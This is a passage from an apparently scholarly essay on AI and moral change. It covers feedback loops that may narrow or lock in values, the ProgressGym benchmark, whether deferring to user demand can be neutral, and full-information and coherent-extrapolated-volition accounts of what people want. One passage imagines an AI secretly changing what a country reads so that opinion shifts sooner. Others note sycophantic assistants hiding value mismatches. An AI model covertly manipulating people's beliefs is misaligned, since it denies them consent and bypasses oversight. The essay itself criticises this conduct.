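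The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the model sharpens opinion. If it gave the majority view exactly 60% of the time, nothing would change, and if it gave the minority view more than its share, opinion would move back towards an even split. Sharpening is plausible because a model that always picks the answer most people prefer will give the majority view far more than 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues studied 15,000 people in five countries and found much more variation in their preferences than in the answers of various language models (cited in Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*).

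The other assumption is that people move halfway to the model each round and stay there. The evidence supports far less than that for a single conversation, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of an AI's effect on political attitudes disappeared within months.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop that can go wrong even if the AI doesn't sharpen anything. In its model, a group of people tries to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking measurements, which are noisy but right on average, and tells an AI their current estimate and how sure they are of it. The AI combines everyone's estimates and broadcasts the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements.

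When a user treats the AI as an independent source, even though its answer already includes her earlier opinion, she counts her own evidence twice and becomes too confident. She then reports this confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everyone else.

How far this goes depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's reported belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. If there are *N* − 1 people and one AI, each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

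(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

If this number is 1 or less, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the weight of old evidence grows faster than new measurements can add to it, and the group settles on a false value with probability 1. In a group of 100 people, 10% trust in each direction gives exactly 1 (100 × 0.1 × 0.1), so slightly more trust is enough to exceed the threshold. Qiu and colleagues caution that large groups won't exceed it automatically, because people tend to give each member's opinion less weight as a group grows.

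"False" here means anything other than exactly right. The earliest measurements dominate the final estimate, and since they are right on average, the group could end up only slightly wrong. The theorem establishes that the group stops learning, however much evidence arrives later. It does not account for fact-checking or any knowledge the AI gets from sources other than its users. It is about a quantity with a true value, so applying it to moral views requires some account of what would make a moral view true.

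Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with different opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played an authority that the others believed to be an expert, but that only read and summarised everyone's opinions. Another model placed each person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

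On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In one case, the simulated people began in two opposed camps with an average opinion near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost everyone was close to 0.9. Some of the simulated people reversed their views, and others hedged theirs.

This shows that the loop can remove disagreement, but it gives little evidence of how often real people would behave this way. The simulated people had instructions on how much to trust the authority and never encountered new evidence. One model played every part, so its own leanings may also have influenced where opinions ended up.

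### What ChatGPT users talked about

The third part of the study uses WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 real conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. Qiu and colleagues discarded about 98,000 conversations that looked automated. They used a language model to extract concepts, such as "climate change", from the rest and arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected to morality, politics or religion.

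Their main measure of diversity is how far up the tree one has to go to find a branch that contains two concepts picked at random from users' messages. The score ranges from 0, when the concepts in a set of messages are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated.

If AI narrows what people think about, diversity should fall over time. Diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence on this point ambiguous.

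They also tested whether the trend changed when the website switched to a new version of a model. A new version has learned from more recent human data, so each switch should complete another turn of the loop. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could examine. On other measures, the result for one of the three was unclear. They then followed the heaviest 1% of users, controlling for factors such as language, time and each person's usage. All six versions of this analysis pointed towards lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the one using the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

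The timing is suggestive, because most other influences on what people talk about change gradually. But several other explanations could fit:

- A new version may be better at certain tasks, so people bring it more of those tasks and fewer of others.
- People may have divided their work differently between GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and rival products. Qiu and colleagues reply that rivals' releases didn't coincide with the switches.
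- The mix of people using the site may have changed. The analysis of individual users addresses this, but its results are weaker.
- OpenAI may have changed the model's style or its willingness to discuss some topics, which could affect conversations without any loop through human data.

Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity fell and call the results early-stage evidence. They suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments, since the companies control which users get which model.

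Another limitation is that the study uses the diversity of topics to measure the diversity of values, and the two can change independently. A message in favour of the death penalty and a message against it both contain the concept "death penalty", so if everyone began arguing about it, topics would become less diverse while values stayed as divided as before. People could also come to agree about everything while discussing as many subjects as ever. The study therefore offers some evidence that model updates narrow the subjects people raise, but very little that they narrow people's values.

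### Does AI broaden views instead?

The rise among GPT-3.5 users is one sign that AI might broaden people's interests. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may discover more uses for a chatbot as they get used to it. Among lighter users, those who had more conversations tended to raise more diverse concepts. But people who found the model dull may have stopped using it, so this pattern doesn't show that using it broadened anyone's interests.

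An experiment by Costello and colleagues is better evidence that AI can loosen a fixed belief. Tomašev and colleagues report that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Such beliefs are often said to be almost immune to argument. But the conversations moved people towards the accepted view, so they don't show that AI would help anyone question an accepted view that is wrong. There is also contrary evidence from experiments that Tomašev and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues cite. In one, people who wrote with help from an opinionated language model shifted towards its opinions.

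Researchers have studied recommender systems for many more years and still haven't settled the similar question of whether they create echo chambers. AI's effect on values probably depends on what the AI does. An assistant that offers the best objection to a user's opinion is unlikely to have the same effect as one that agrees with her. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the one that agreed, which gives companies competing for users' approval a reason to build assistants that reinforce users' existing views.

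### Drift, entrenchment and deliberate lock-in

Even if AI reinforces present values, people might later change them. How hard that would be depends on which of three things has happened.

Values drift when they change or narrow gradually without anyone intending it. Drift can do harm, but new arguments or events can reverse it. If the drops in WildChat reflect values at all, they show drift at most.

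Values become entrenched when evidence that would once have changed them no longer can. Suppose that, in the toy loop, new evidence persuades 5% of the population to abandon the view in each round. If the evidence arrives when 60% hold the view, the loop adds only 4.6 percentage points, so support starts to fall and eventually collapses. If the same evidence arrives one round later, when 65% hold the view, the loop adds 6.2 points, so support keeps growing and settles at about 88%.

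Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model a milder kind of entrenchment. Each person in their model has a personal assistant that learns her values and pulls her back towards its picture of them, which is always slightly out of date. Meanwhile the values that suit her society are changing. If they change at a steady pace, she ends up behind them by

(1/w) × (1 + α/λ) steps

Here *w* is how quickly she adapts on her own, α is how strongly the assistant pulls her back, and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of her. These symbols are unrelated to the trust weights in the other model. At the paper's default settings, *w* is 0.05 and both α and λ are 0.1, and the assistant's pull leaves her 40 steps behind instead of 20. Raising α to 0.5 leaves her 120 steps behind, but raising λ to 0.5 as well brings the lag back to 40.

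A user may not notice when her values and her assistant's are out of date together. People in the model decide whether to keep using an assistant by how well it matches their own values, so she will go on trusting it. Sycophancy makes this worse by hiding any mismatch.

Society can slow down too, which Tomašev and colleagues call "double stagnation". Institutions partly follow public opinion, so people who change slowly also slow their institutions. If institutions respond to opinion as quickly as people learn from their surroundings, norms at the default settings change at a third of the pace that outside events alone would set, compared with half if assistants had no pull.

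Yet these equations don't make values permanently fixed. If society's norms change abruptly and then hold still, the assistant eventually catches up with its user and its pull disappears, so recovery is slow but possible. The model also assumes, without testing, that assistants pull people towards their past values. It offers some reassurance to defenders of preferences, because an AI that keeps learning what people want will change as they change, unlike an AI with a fixed list of principles.

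In deliberate lock-in, by contrast, someone builds an institution to make values last. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of ancient China, where many schools of thought competed until the Han dynasty made Confucianism its official ideology. Confucianism largely kept that position until the early twentieth century. Still, rulers died, their successors disagreed, and scholars reinterpreted the texts.

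Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI able to do everything people can do could remove these sources of change. Software can store a detailed description of someone's values and correct any copying errors. An institution run by AI could consult the original copies when it met a case nobody had foreseen. They think such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years or more if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

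This is the strongest case for irreversibility, but it depends least on chatbots that please their users. It requires far more capable AI, and a coalition or conqueror that plans to make its values permanent. Serving people's preferences wouldn't create an institution like that by accident, but it wouldn't prevent one either. If most people wanted to protect their religion or constitution forever, serving them could mean helping them do it.

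### Training AI to keep up with moral change

One response to these risks is to build AI systems that expect values to change. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a test for this. The researchers trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on writing from each of the nine centuries from the 13th to the 21st, and used the resulting 18 models as stand-ins for people of those times. The AI system being tested moves forward one century at a time and learns from the preferences of each century's stand-in. The researchers compare its values with the stand-ins' on 19 dimensions.

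They tried two kinds of method. One retrains the system on each new century's preferences. The other extends the trend in past preferences and trains the system on the result, much as one might train for 40% support for a practice after seeing support fall from 60% to 50%. The table gives the best score for each kind, and higher is better.

| Task | What earns a high score | Following | Extrapolating |
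|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow | Matching the values of the current century | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| PG-Predict | Matching the values of later centuries | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| PG-Coevolve | Influencing the stand-ins so that they come closer to later centuries' values | 38.6 | 39.0 |

PG-Coevolve is the closest to lock-in, because the AI and the stand-ins learn from each other. Forecasting did not clearly beat following on any of the tasks. But a more elaborate extrapolation did better with RLHF, scoring 29.5 against 23.3 on PG-Predict, perhaps because it was more stable. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They found that their stand-ins reflect historical changes in values only to a limited extent. The texts are also overwhelmingly in English.

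Trends can also reverse. In the texts they collected, religious content peaked in the 16th century and fell steeply after the 17th, so a system that extrapolated from the earlier rise would have forecast the wrong direction.

*ProgressGym* claims to be strictly neutral about the direction of moral progress, but two of its three tasks reward an AI for being closer to the values of later centuries, so its scoring treats later values as better. An accurate forecaster of German politics in 1928 would have predicted growing support for the Nazis, and this kind of scoring would have rewarded an AI for adopting Nazi values early.

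Tomašev and colleagues propose a less ambitious approach called adaptive alignment. When a user no longer fit in with her society, an assistant would influence her less and update its model of her faster, so that she could adapt. In their simulation of a sudden change in norms, this freed the user from values that no longer suited her surroundings.

Adaptive alignment relies on a similar assumption, because in its model, fitting in with current conditions counts as success. Its proponents admit that the model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, and that loyalty to older values may sometimes protect people. For example, if a country turned against a minority, adaptive alignment would help a tolerant person stop being tolerant.

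### Acting on a forecast

Suppose an AI system in London in 1955, when sex between men was still a crime, had correctly forecast that most people would come to accept same-sex relationships. It could have told a frightened gay man that there were good arguments that he had done nothing wrong, and refused to help a policeman entrap him. Or it could have quietly changed what the whole country read so that opinion shifted sooner.

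Giving the man arguments imposes nothing on him. Refusing to help the policeman does hold him to a moral judgement he hasn't accepted, but the reason to refuse is what would happen to the man, not the forecast. That reason would be just as good if public opinion were never going to change.

Rearranging what people read is the clearest imposition, even though the forecast was right. People would have lost the chance to reach the conclusion through their own arguments, and they couldn't consent to influence they didn't know about. No one could check the forecast afterwards either, because the system would have helped make it true. People's later approval wouldn't justify the influence, just as a reader's new taste for outrage doesn't justify the feed that created it.

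A defender of acting early could reply that waiting also harms people. An assistant that helped the policeman because most people approved would have taken part in a wrong and made the law easier to enforce. That is a good objection to serving every present preference, but it supports a judgement that the law was wrong, and a developer has to defend that judgement on its merits, regardless of what people will think in 2050.

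A forecast can still be useful as a warning that a question isn't closed. An AI system might respond by avoiding irreversible actions, or by making sure users can find the case against a popular practice. Dale and Saad think a powerful AI should err towards changing its values too little in response to debunking arguments, provided that people can correct it. A mistaken change could make an otherwise safe system dangerous, while people can later correct a failure to change. As one safeguard, they suggest giving power to a group of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. But inaction also preserves the mistakes people are already making.

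Williams recommends putting more effort into finding our moral mistakes and keeping society flexible enough to act quickly when we find one. This doesn't require anyone to know which present values are wrong. MacAskill similarly wants a world that goes on exploring moral ideas, but he points out a paradox. To keep values open to change, a society may have to make some things very hard to change, such as the freedom to criticise what most people believe, and most people may not want to protect that freedom.

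## Whether deferring to demand can be neutral

If most people opposed the freedom to criticise popular beliefs, a developer who protected it would be taking a side. Some developers hope to avoid taking sides by giving people what they ask for. If a company's assistant helps one user plan a pilgrimage and another plan a weekend of gambling, the company seems to express no opinion about religion or gambling. It has let each user decide what is worth wanting. OpenAI makes this kind of argument for having its models follow instructions.

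Philosophers have long debated whether a state can be neutral in this way. Liberals such as John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin held that it should be neutral between conceptions of the good, or views about what makes a life worth living. Perfectionists think the state may encourage worthwhile ways of life and discourage worthless ones, as *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism* (Tahzib, 2019) explains. A company can't tax or imprison anyone, so it may have less reason to be neutral than a state. But *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same questions about neutrality arise for AI developers.

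### Neutral reasons and neutral effects

A policy can be neutral in two ways, which Patten (2012) defines roughly as follows in *Liberal Neutrality*. A policy has neutrality of justification if the fundamental reason for it doesn't involve judging the value of a particular conception of the good. It has neutrality of effect if it doesn't make one conception more successful than its rivals, compared with some baseline. Success can mean winning more followers or becoming easier to live by.

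In one of Patten's examples, a local authority opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many residents want softball and only a handful want cricket. The authority has no opinion about which game is better, so its reason for opening the field is neutral. But the softball players now have a place to play, while the cricketers still can't find enough people for a match.

Rawls wrote that neutrality may mean that the state does nothing intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine over another. This definition concerns the state's intentions, not its effects. Patten, drawing on Will Kymlicka, points out that even basic liberties have unequal effects, because dull or unpopular ways of life lose members once people are free to leave. Most liberals therefore don't ask the state to be neutral in its effects. Joseph Raz used a stricter definition in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).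 According to Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), Raz thought that being neutral means helping or hindering the parties equally, and doing so because the effect is equal. Raz argued that no state can do this.

A developer that defers to demand can claim to take no side on what is worth wanting. This claim is about the developer's reasons, so it requires only neutrality of justification. But a neutral reason can support a very partial policy. Patten imagines legislators who have no idea whether a religion is true, but make it the official one because this would strengthen the state's authority. Similarly, a company might have its assistant favour the majority religion because this sells more subscriptions. The company would have made no judgement about any religion, but members of other religions would have good reason to complain.

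Patten proposes neutrality of treatment for such cases. A state is neutral in this sense if its policies accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally, however well each then does. The open playing field passes this test and the official religion fails it. An AI system would pass if it responded to everyone's wants by the same rules.

### Five choices that deference leaves open

Suppose a family has an assistant that answers invitations for them. A football coach invites their 15-year-old daughter, Maya, to play on Sunday mornings, when the family goes to church. The developer designed the assistant to do whatever the family wants, but that leaves five choices open.

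| Choice | A setting that accepts the invitation | A setting that declines it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose wants count | Maya's, because it is her Sunday | Her father's, because he is responsible for her and holds the account |
| Which signal to use | What she does: she has said yes to every match so far | What she says: she has told the assistant that church matters more to her |
| At what moment | This week, when all her friends are playing | Last January, when she asked it to keep Sundays free |
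| What default to apply | If nobody replies in time, accept anything that fits an empty slot | If nobody replies in time, decline |
| How to settle conflicts | By majority: Maya and her mother outvote her father | By veto: anyone with a strong objection can block it |

A developer could defend any of these settings without claiming that football is better than church, or the reverse. Five choices with two settings each allow 32 versions of the feature, and all of them do what the family wants in some sense. Two families that want the same things could spend their Sundays differently because they bought different assistants.

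Some of these settings favour one way of life over another across many families. Maya's church doesn't send invitations, and her family has never put the service in the calendar because nobody needed a reminder. An assistant that fills empty slots will therefore favour activities that come with invitations over habits that nobody writes down. If a million families each received one invitation like Maya's and 10% forgot to answer, the default would determine how 100,000 families spent a Sunday morning.

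The assistant could stay out of the family's disagreement, but that would also have predictable effects. Raz borrowed an example from Alan Montefiore in which two children each ask their father to take their side in a quarrel. If he refuses to intervene, the older and stronger child will win. Raz concluded that acting neutrally can be unfair. If Maya's assistant leaves the decision to the family, whoever controls the account will probably get their way.

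It may also be impossible to say which default is neutral. Raz considered a war between Somalia and Ethiopia in which Uruguay traded with neither country. Suppose Uruguay could have sold both sides a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay had to start selling in order to be neutral. But most people would say that starting to supply one side during the war would break its neutrality. Raz thought there are always several such baselines, with no rational grounds for choosing between them.

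Wojciech Sadurski replied that the baseline depends on what the parties could reasonably expect. Iwasa objected that reasonable expectations can differ even in the same circumstances. Sadurski's reply seems to work better for familiar arrangements than for new ones, because people have settled expectations about what a postman will do with an invitation, but not about an assistant that answers it for them.

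Letting each family choose its own settings would help, but someone would still have to decide which family member chooses and which settings apply until then. The developer also has to decide what to ask. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are infinitely many comparisons a system could ask a person to make, so it needs some idea of what values are before it can pick useful ones. For example, a system could learn whether someone values integrity by asking whether she would keep a promise under pressure, but not by asking only about prices and delivery times.

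### One helicopter and a hundred villagers

Companies that sell to consumers often treat spending as the signal of what people want, and when customers want incompatible things, they favour whoever will pay more. This form of consumer sovereignty gives more say to people with more money.

Suppose a man would pay $1,000 to fly his helicopter over a village at dawn, and each of the 100 villagers would pay $5 to stop him. An AI system that manages the airspace has to decide whether he may fly.

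| Rule | For the flight | Against it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total willingness to pay | $1,000 | $500 | He flies |
| Headcount | 1 | 100 | He doesn't |

Willingness to pay has an advantage over a headcount because it can show how much people care. If everyone in the example had the same income, the man's offer would suggest that he cares far more about flying than any one villager cares about stopping him. He could also give each villager $6, for a total of $600. If they would put up with the noise for that much, everyone would prefer this to having no flight. But the rule lets him fly whether or not he pays them, and if he keeps his money, the villagers have to put up with the noise without compensation.

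The result also depends on how much money people have. Suppose the man earns $1 million a year and each villager earns $5,000. His $1,000 and a villager's $5 are then both 0.1% of a year's income. Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, the flight matters about as much to each villager as it does to the man, and the total is roughly 100 to 1 against it.

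A headcount isn't neutral either, since it would stop the flight even if the villagers barely minded the noise and the man was on his way to see his dying daughter. Choosing between these rules means deciding whether strength of feeling should count, and whether rich people's feelings should count for more. Voting rules such as the Borda count raise similar questions.

A defender of markets could appeal to neutrality of treatment, because everyone faces the same prices whatever they want to buy. Patten accepts that relying on the market can be a way of treating conceptions of the good equally, although people with unusual or expensive tastes will find it harder to satisfy them. But a market can treat softball and cricket alike and still give a rich cricketer far more influence than a poor one. Patten describes Rawls's proposal to let citizens buy extra public goods through the government,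 each paying in proportion to her benefit. Rawls meant this only for a society that already distributed income and wealth justly. If the distribution is not just, a developer who follows demand also accepts it as the right way to weight people's wants.

### If people's work matters less

The distribution of money could change a great deal if AI does more of the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy now serves human wants fairly well because it depends on human workers. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so businesses have a reason to provide it. The paper notes that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and that labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century.

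Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could do nearly all cognitive work better than people. Companies that replaced human workers would then outcompete companies that kept them, and a smaller share of the economy's income would go to wages.

In the helicopter example, suppose the villagers lose their jobs to AI and their incomes fall from $5,000 to $1,000. If each would still give up 0.1% of her income to stop the flight, the village can now offer only $100. The villagers mind the noise as much as before, but they have a fifth of the influence on a system that goes by willingness to pay. They would also find it harder to outbid a data centre for water or electricity. Strikes wouldn't work against employers that don't need workers, and boycotts would matter less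 because the villagers would have little to spend.

This argument depends on what happens to the income that no longer goes to wages. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people might still benefit from economic growth through capital ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income. But people could become richer and still lose influence over what the economy produces. Suppose households spend $70 of every $100 in the economy. If their spending doubled while all other spending grew twentyfold, they would spend $140 out of $740, and their share would fall from 70% to about 19%.

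None of this has happened on that scale, and labour's share of income has long been stable, which is some evidence that economies adapt to automation. The argument is more useful here as a test of what neutral reasons can guarantee. A developer could follow demand throughout such a change without altering its policy or judging anyone's way of life. Its reasons would be as neutral as they were at the start, even if its products came to serve a small group of owners.

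### Degrees of neutrality

Defenders of deference can accept all this and reply that neutrality is a matter of degree. Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality is impossible for AI. A moderate answer is itself a political position, and saying nothing can favour the stronger side. Models also pick up biases from their training data and from the people who rate their answers. But Fisher and colleagues think developers should still try to approximate neutrality, because doing so respects people's autonomy and makes it harder for AI to manipulate them. They describe eight techniques, and the table shows how each might apply when a user asks whether to vote for higher school taxes.

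| Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | People may not get information they need |
| Avoidance | It explains how school taxes work | Stating the current rate may look like approval of it |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It gives an opinion and labels it as biased | The opinion can still influence her |
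| Uniform neutrality | It treats her question as it would anyone else's | It can't fit the answer to her own values |
| Reflective neutrality | It answers from her own political outlook | It may reinforce what she already thinks |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Rival assistants with different biases give different answers | It needs real variety among assistants |

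Reflective neutrality is the closest to deference, since the system adopts the user's bias. Fisher and colleagues rate it well for usefulness, clarity and user control, but not for fairness, which they define as impartial treatment of all viewpoints. They rate uniform neutrality well for fairness but not for user control. Deference therefore approximates reflective neutrality but not uniform neutrality. A socialist and a conservative can each have an assistant that shares their politics, but neither gets an impartial answer.

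Fisher and colleagues take the idea that neutrality comes in degrees from Raz, but according to Iwasa, Raz thought that a state couldn't even approximate neutrality. The two positions may be compatible, because neutrality could come in degrees even if people can't agree on the baseline from which to measure them.

Iwasa also gives a numerical example. If one person wants −4 units of something and another wants 6, a state can provide 1, which is equally far from both. If a third person wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa says the state could get closer to neutrality by providing 1,000 units, although nobody wants that. But 1,000 is closer to neutral only if we compare the distances as ratios. At 1,000 units, the three people are 1,004, 994 and 999 units from what they want, so the largest difference between those distances is 10. At 1 unit, the largest difference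 is only 5. The example is better evidence that equal distance is a poor definition of neutrality than that trying to approximate neutrality is hopeless.

Maya's calendar shows how a developer can make an assistant more neutral without solving the problem of baselines. An assistant that fills every empty slot favours invitations over unwritten habits. If it asks each family during set-up which times to keep free, it treats the two more equally. Asking isn't perfectly neutral, since it still favours people who plan ahead, but it removes an advantage that invitations had for no good reason.

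Deference also requires fewer judgements than some alternatives. If the developer aimed the assistant at what was best for Maya, it would still have to decide whose good counted, what evidence to use, what period to consider, what to do by default and how to settle conflicts. It would also have to decide whether church or football was better for her. Avoiding that extra judgement is an advantage, but a single default that affects millions of people may matter more than many opinions that the assistant rarely uses.

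### Even-handedness about human rights

Fisher and colleagues tested how GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1 handle political questions. On questions about political opinions, GPT-4o presented several reasonable views 99.3% of the time. R1 took a side without disclosing its bias in about 21% of answers, and Llama did so in about 8%.

The researchers also turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions, and decided in advance that a model should answer them directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Claude was too even-handed by this standard, presenting several views on 68.8% of the questions and avoiding another 16.7%.

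These models are old, and the scores are rough. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed on only 75% of the small sample they reviewed. Even with a perfect classifier, someone would have had to decide which questions call for balance, and Fisher and colleagues describe their choices as subjective. Many people would agree that a model shouldn't present two sides on whether slavery is wrong, because they think one side is right.

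### Why a developer would defer

A developer also needs a reason to defer, and that reason won't be neutral. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* describes Charles Larmore's objection that Mill's defence of liberal principles relies on the value of individuality, which people can reasonably reject. A religious community that prizes obedience could make the same objection to an assistant that encourages each member to decide for herself.

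In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, Kymlicka (1989) replies to a similar charge, that the liberal state favours individualistic ways of life by ignoring the social side of people's good. He argues that his opponents misread liberal theory. But the charge may be harder to answer for an assistant that learns only from individual users, because it has no direct way to learn what a group such as a congregation wants collectively. It may learn that one member would like Sunday mornings free but not that the choir needs her.

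Patten accepts that neutrality rests on values that aren't neutral. He bases neutrality on people's fair opportunity to live by their own conception of the good, and argues that this gives the state a strong but not decisive reason to be neutral. This explains why neutrality has limits. If Maya's father told the assistant to hide the coach's invitation from her, obeying him would deny her the opportunity that justified deferring to people. The developer could consistently refuse him, but it couldn't claim to take no sides.

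Even some perfectionists can accept limited neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes the principle that the state should be neutral between ideals that have followers in its society and that reason can't rank. Someone who holds this view might want an assistant to be neutral between church and football, but not between football and compulsive gambling.

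A developer that defers to demand can still claim to treat users' choices neutrally, mainly when those choices affect the person who makes them. It can help with a pilgrimage and a gambling weekend by the same rules, without ranking them, and let users see and change those rules. It can't claim that religion and gambling will then do equally well, or that responding to what people spend gives everyone an equal say. It also has to defend its rules, including the choice to let gamblers decide for themselves.

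## Aiming at what people would want if better informed

Suppose a man bets every weekend because he thinks a run of losses makes a win more likely. If he knew that it doesn't, he might stop. A developer who lets gamblers decide for themselves may therefore be serving preferences based on a mistake. The developer could instead aim at what the man would want if he were better informed, but would first need a way to correct the preferences he has now.

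### Full information

Philosophers developed this idea as an account of what is good for a person. On a full-information account, something is good for her if she would want it for herself once she fully understood her options and what each would be like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea partly to Mill, who thought the best judge of two options is someone fully acquainted with both.

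Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), described the correction as a kind of therapy. A person repeatedly confronts her desires with the relevant facts, as vividly as possible, and a desire is rational if it survives. The gambler would go over the odds and his past losses until they sank in, and his wish to bet would either fade or persist. Brandt wanted any change to come from facts and logic alone, without praise, blame or rewards.

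However, being fully informed can itself change what a person wants. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a film and doesn't know when it starts. She should look up the time, but a fully informed version of her wouldn't want to, because she would already know it.

In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of him "would want himself to want" in his actual situation. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A version of him who knew this would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

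### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to all of humanity. He asked what aim programmers should give a superintelligent AI, assuming they could do so reliably. He thought that if they gave it a list of moral principles, they would probably get the list wrong, and people might have to live with the mistakes forever. He proposed that the AI should instead work out what people would want if they knew more and had grown in certain ways, and act where those wishes agreed.

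The AI would start with its own knowledge of the world and information about living people, perhaps including complete readouts of their brains. It would model how each person makes decisions, change the model, and predict what the changed person would want. Yudkowsky describes four main changes.

| What the AI imagines | What it changes | Yudkowsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| People knew more | Their false beliefs | Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B |
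| They thought faster | How long or how well they think | After another week's thought, someone would find a much simpler way to reach a banana |
| They were more the people they wished they were | Traits they would disown | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing |
| They had grown up further together | How they influence each other | The AI shouldn't predict what someone would become alone in a padded cell |

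People's own wishes would also govern the procedure. For example, before counting one of Fred's desires, the AI would consider whether Fred would want that desire to count.

The AI would then compare the results across people. This isn't a majority vote, because a strong and settled wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. A prediction would count for less if it was uncertain, contradicted itself, or was hard to explain to the person as she is now. (Yudkowsky calls these problems spread, muddle and distance.)

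The AI would also need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying all the cheesecake, but not encouraging them to fill their lives with it. He later doubted whether rules like these belonged in the first version, because they could make that version too hard to improve.

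The result would be a decision about what to build next, which could be another AI, a constitution or nothing. Yudkowsky calls the procedure an "initial dynamic" because people's extrapolated wishes could replace it. If those wishes were against the whole project, the AI would shut itself down.

Checking the result before acting on it would be hard. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted future and either approve it or stop the AI. But he points out that an American from 1800 would have been horrified by much of America in 2000, including interracial marriage. A judge who stopped everything that shocked her could also stop moral progress.

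### Judging a life from inside another

Both proposals assume that a person could become informed enough to compare all the lives open to her. In a 1994 paper, Sobel argued that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can spoil her judgement of another. In his example, a person can't compare all the first kisses she could have had by trying each one, because the second would no longer be a first kiss.

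As Muehlhauser and crazy88 explain, Sobel considered having an ideal adviser live each life, with her memory wiped in between, and then restoring all the memories at once. But remembering a life is different from living it, especially for someone whose outlook has changed. The process might also drive her mad. And after living as an ideal being, she might see her ordinary self as we would see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

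Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, adds that choosing a life can mean choosing who to become. One of her examples, according to a review by Norlin (1995), is a choice between paying sympathetic attention to other people and being resolutely obtuse. An adviser would have to change so completely to appreciate each life from the inside that she would have no stable personality from which to prefer either.

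Rosati also doubts that the adviser would have any authority over the person she advised. The adviser would need empathy to understand how a tactless woman hurts her friends, but the woman herself may lack it. The woman might then have no more reason to follow the advice than someone who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate lover wants her to.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows the adviser is hard to imagine, but not that such an adviser is impossible. He adds that Rosati's argument only counts against accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. An account based on what she would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing might escape it. It is also doubtful that people always have to live a life to judge it. Someone who became addicted to heroin would know more about what it is like, but his wish for more heroin wouldn't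 be a good reason to give him any.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) shows how the problem arises in ordinary decisions. An experience can teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way and can also change what she cares about most. Paul thinks that having a child often does both. A woman who doesn't want children can read about parenthood and talk to parents, but she can't know what it would be like for her. If she had a child, she might be glad she did, partly because having the child had changed what she wanted.

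An assistant that predicted this change would still have to decide whether the change counted in favour of having a child. Paul suggests that people can choose such experiences to discover who they will become. But that is a reason for the woman to weigh for herself, and an AI can't infer from its prediction whether she wants to find out.

### When the order changes the answer

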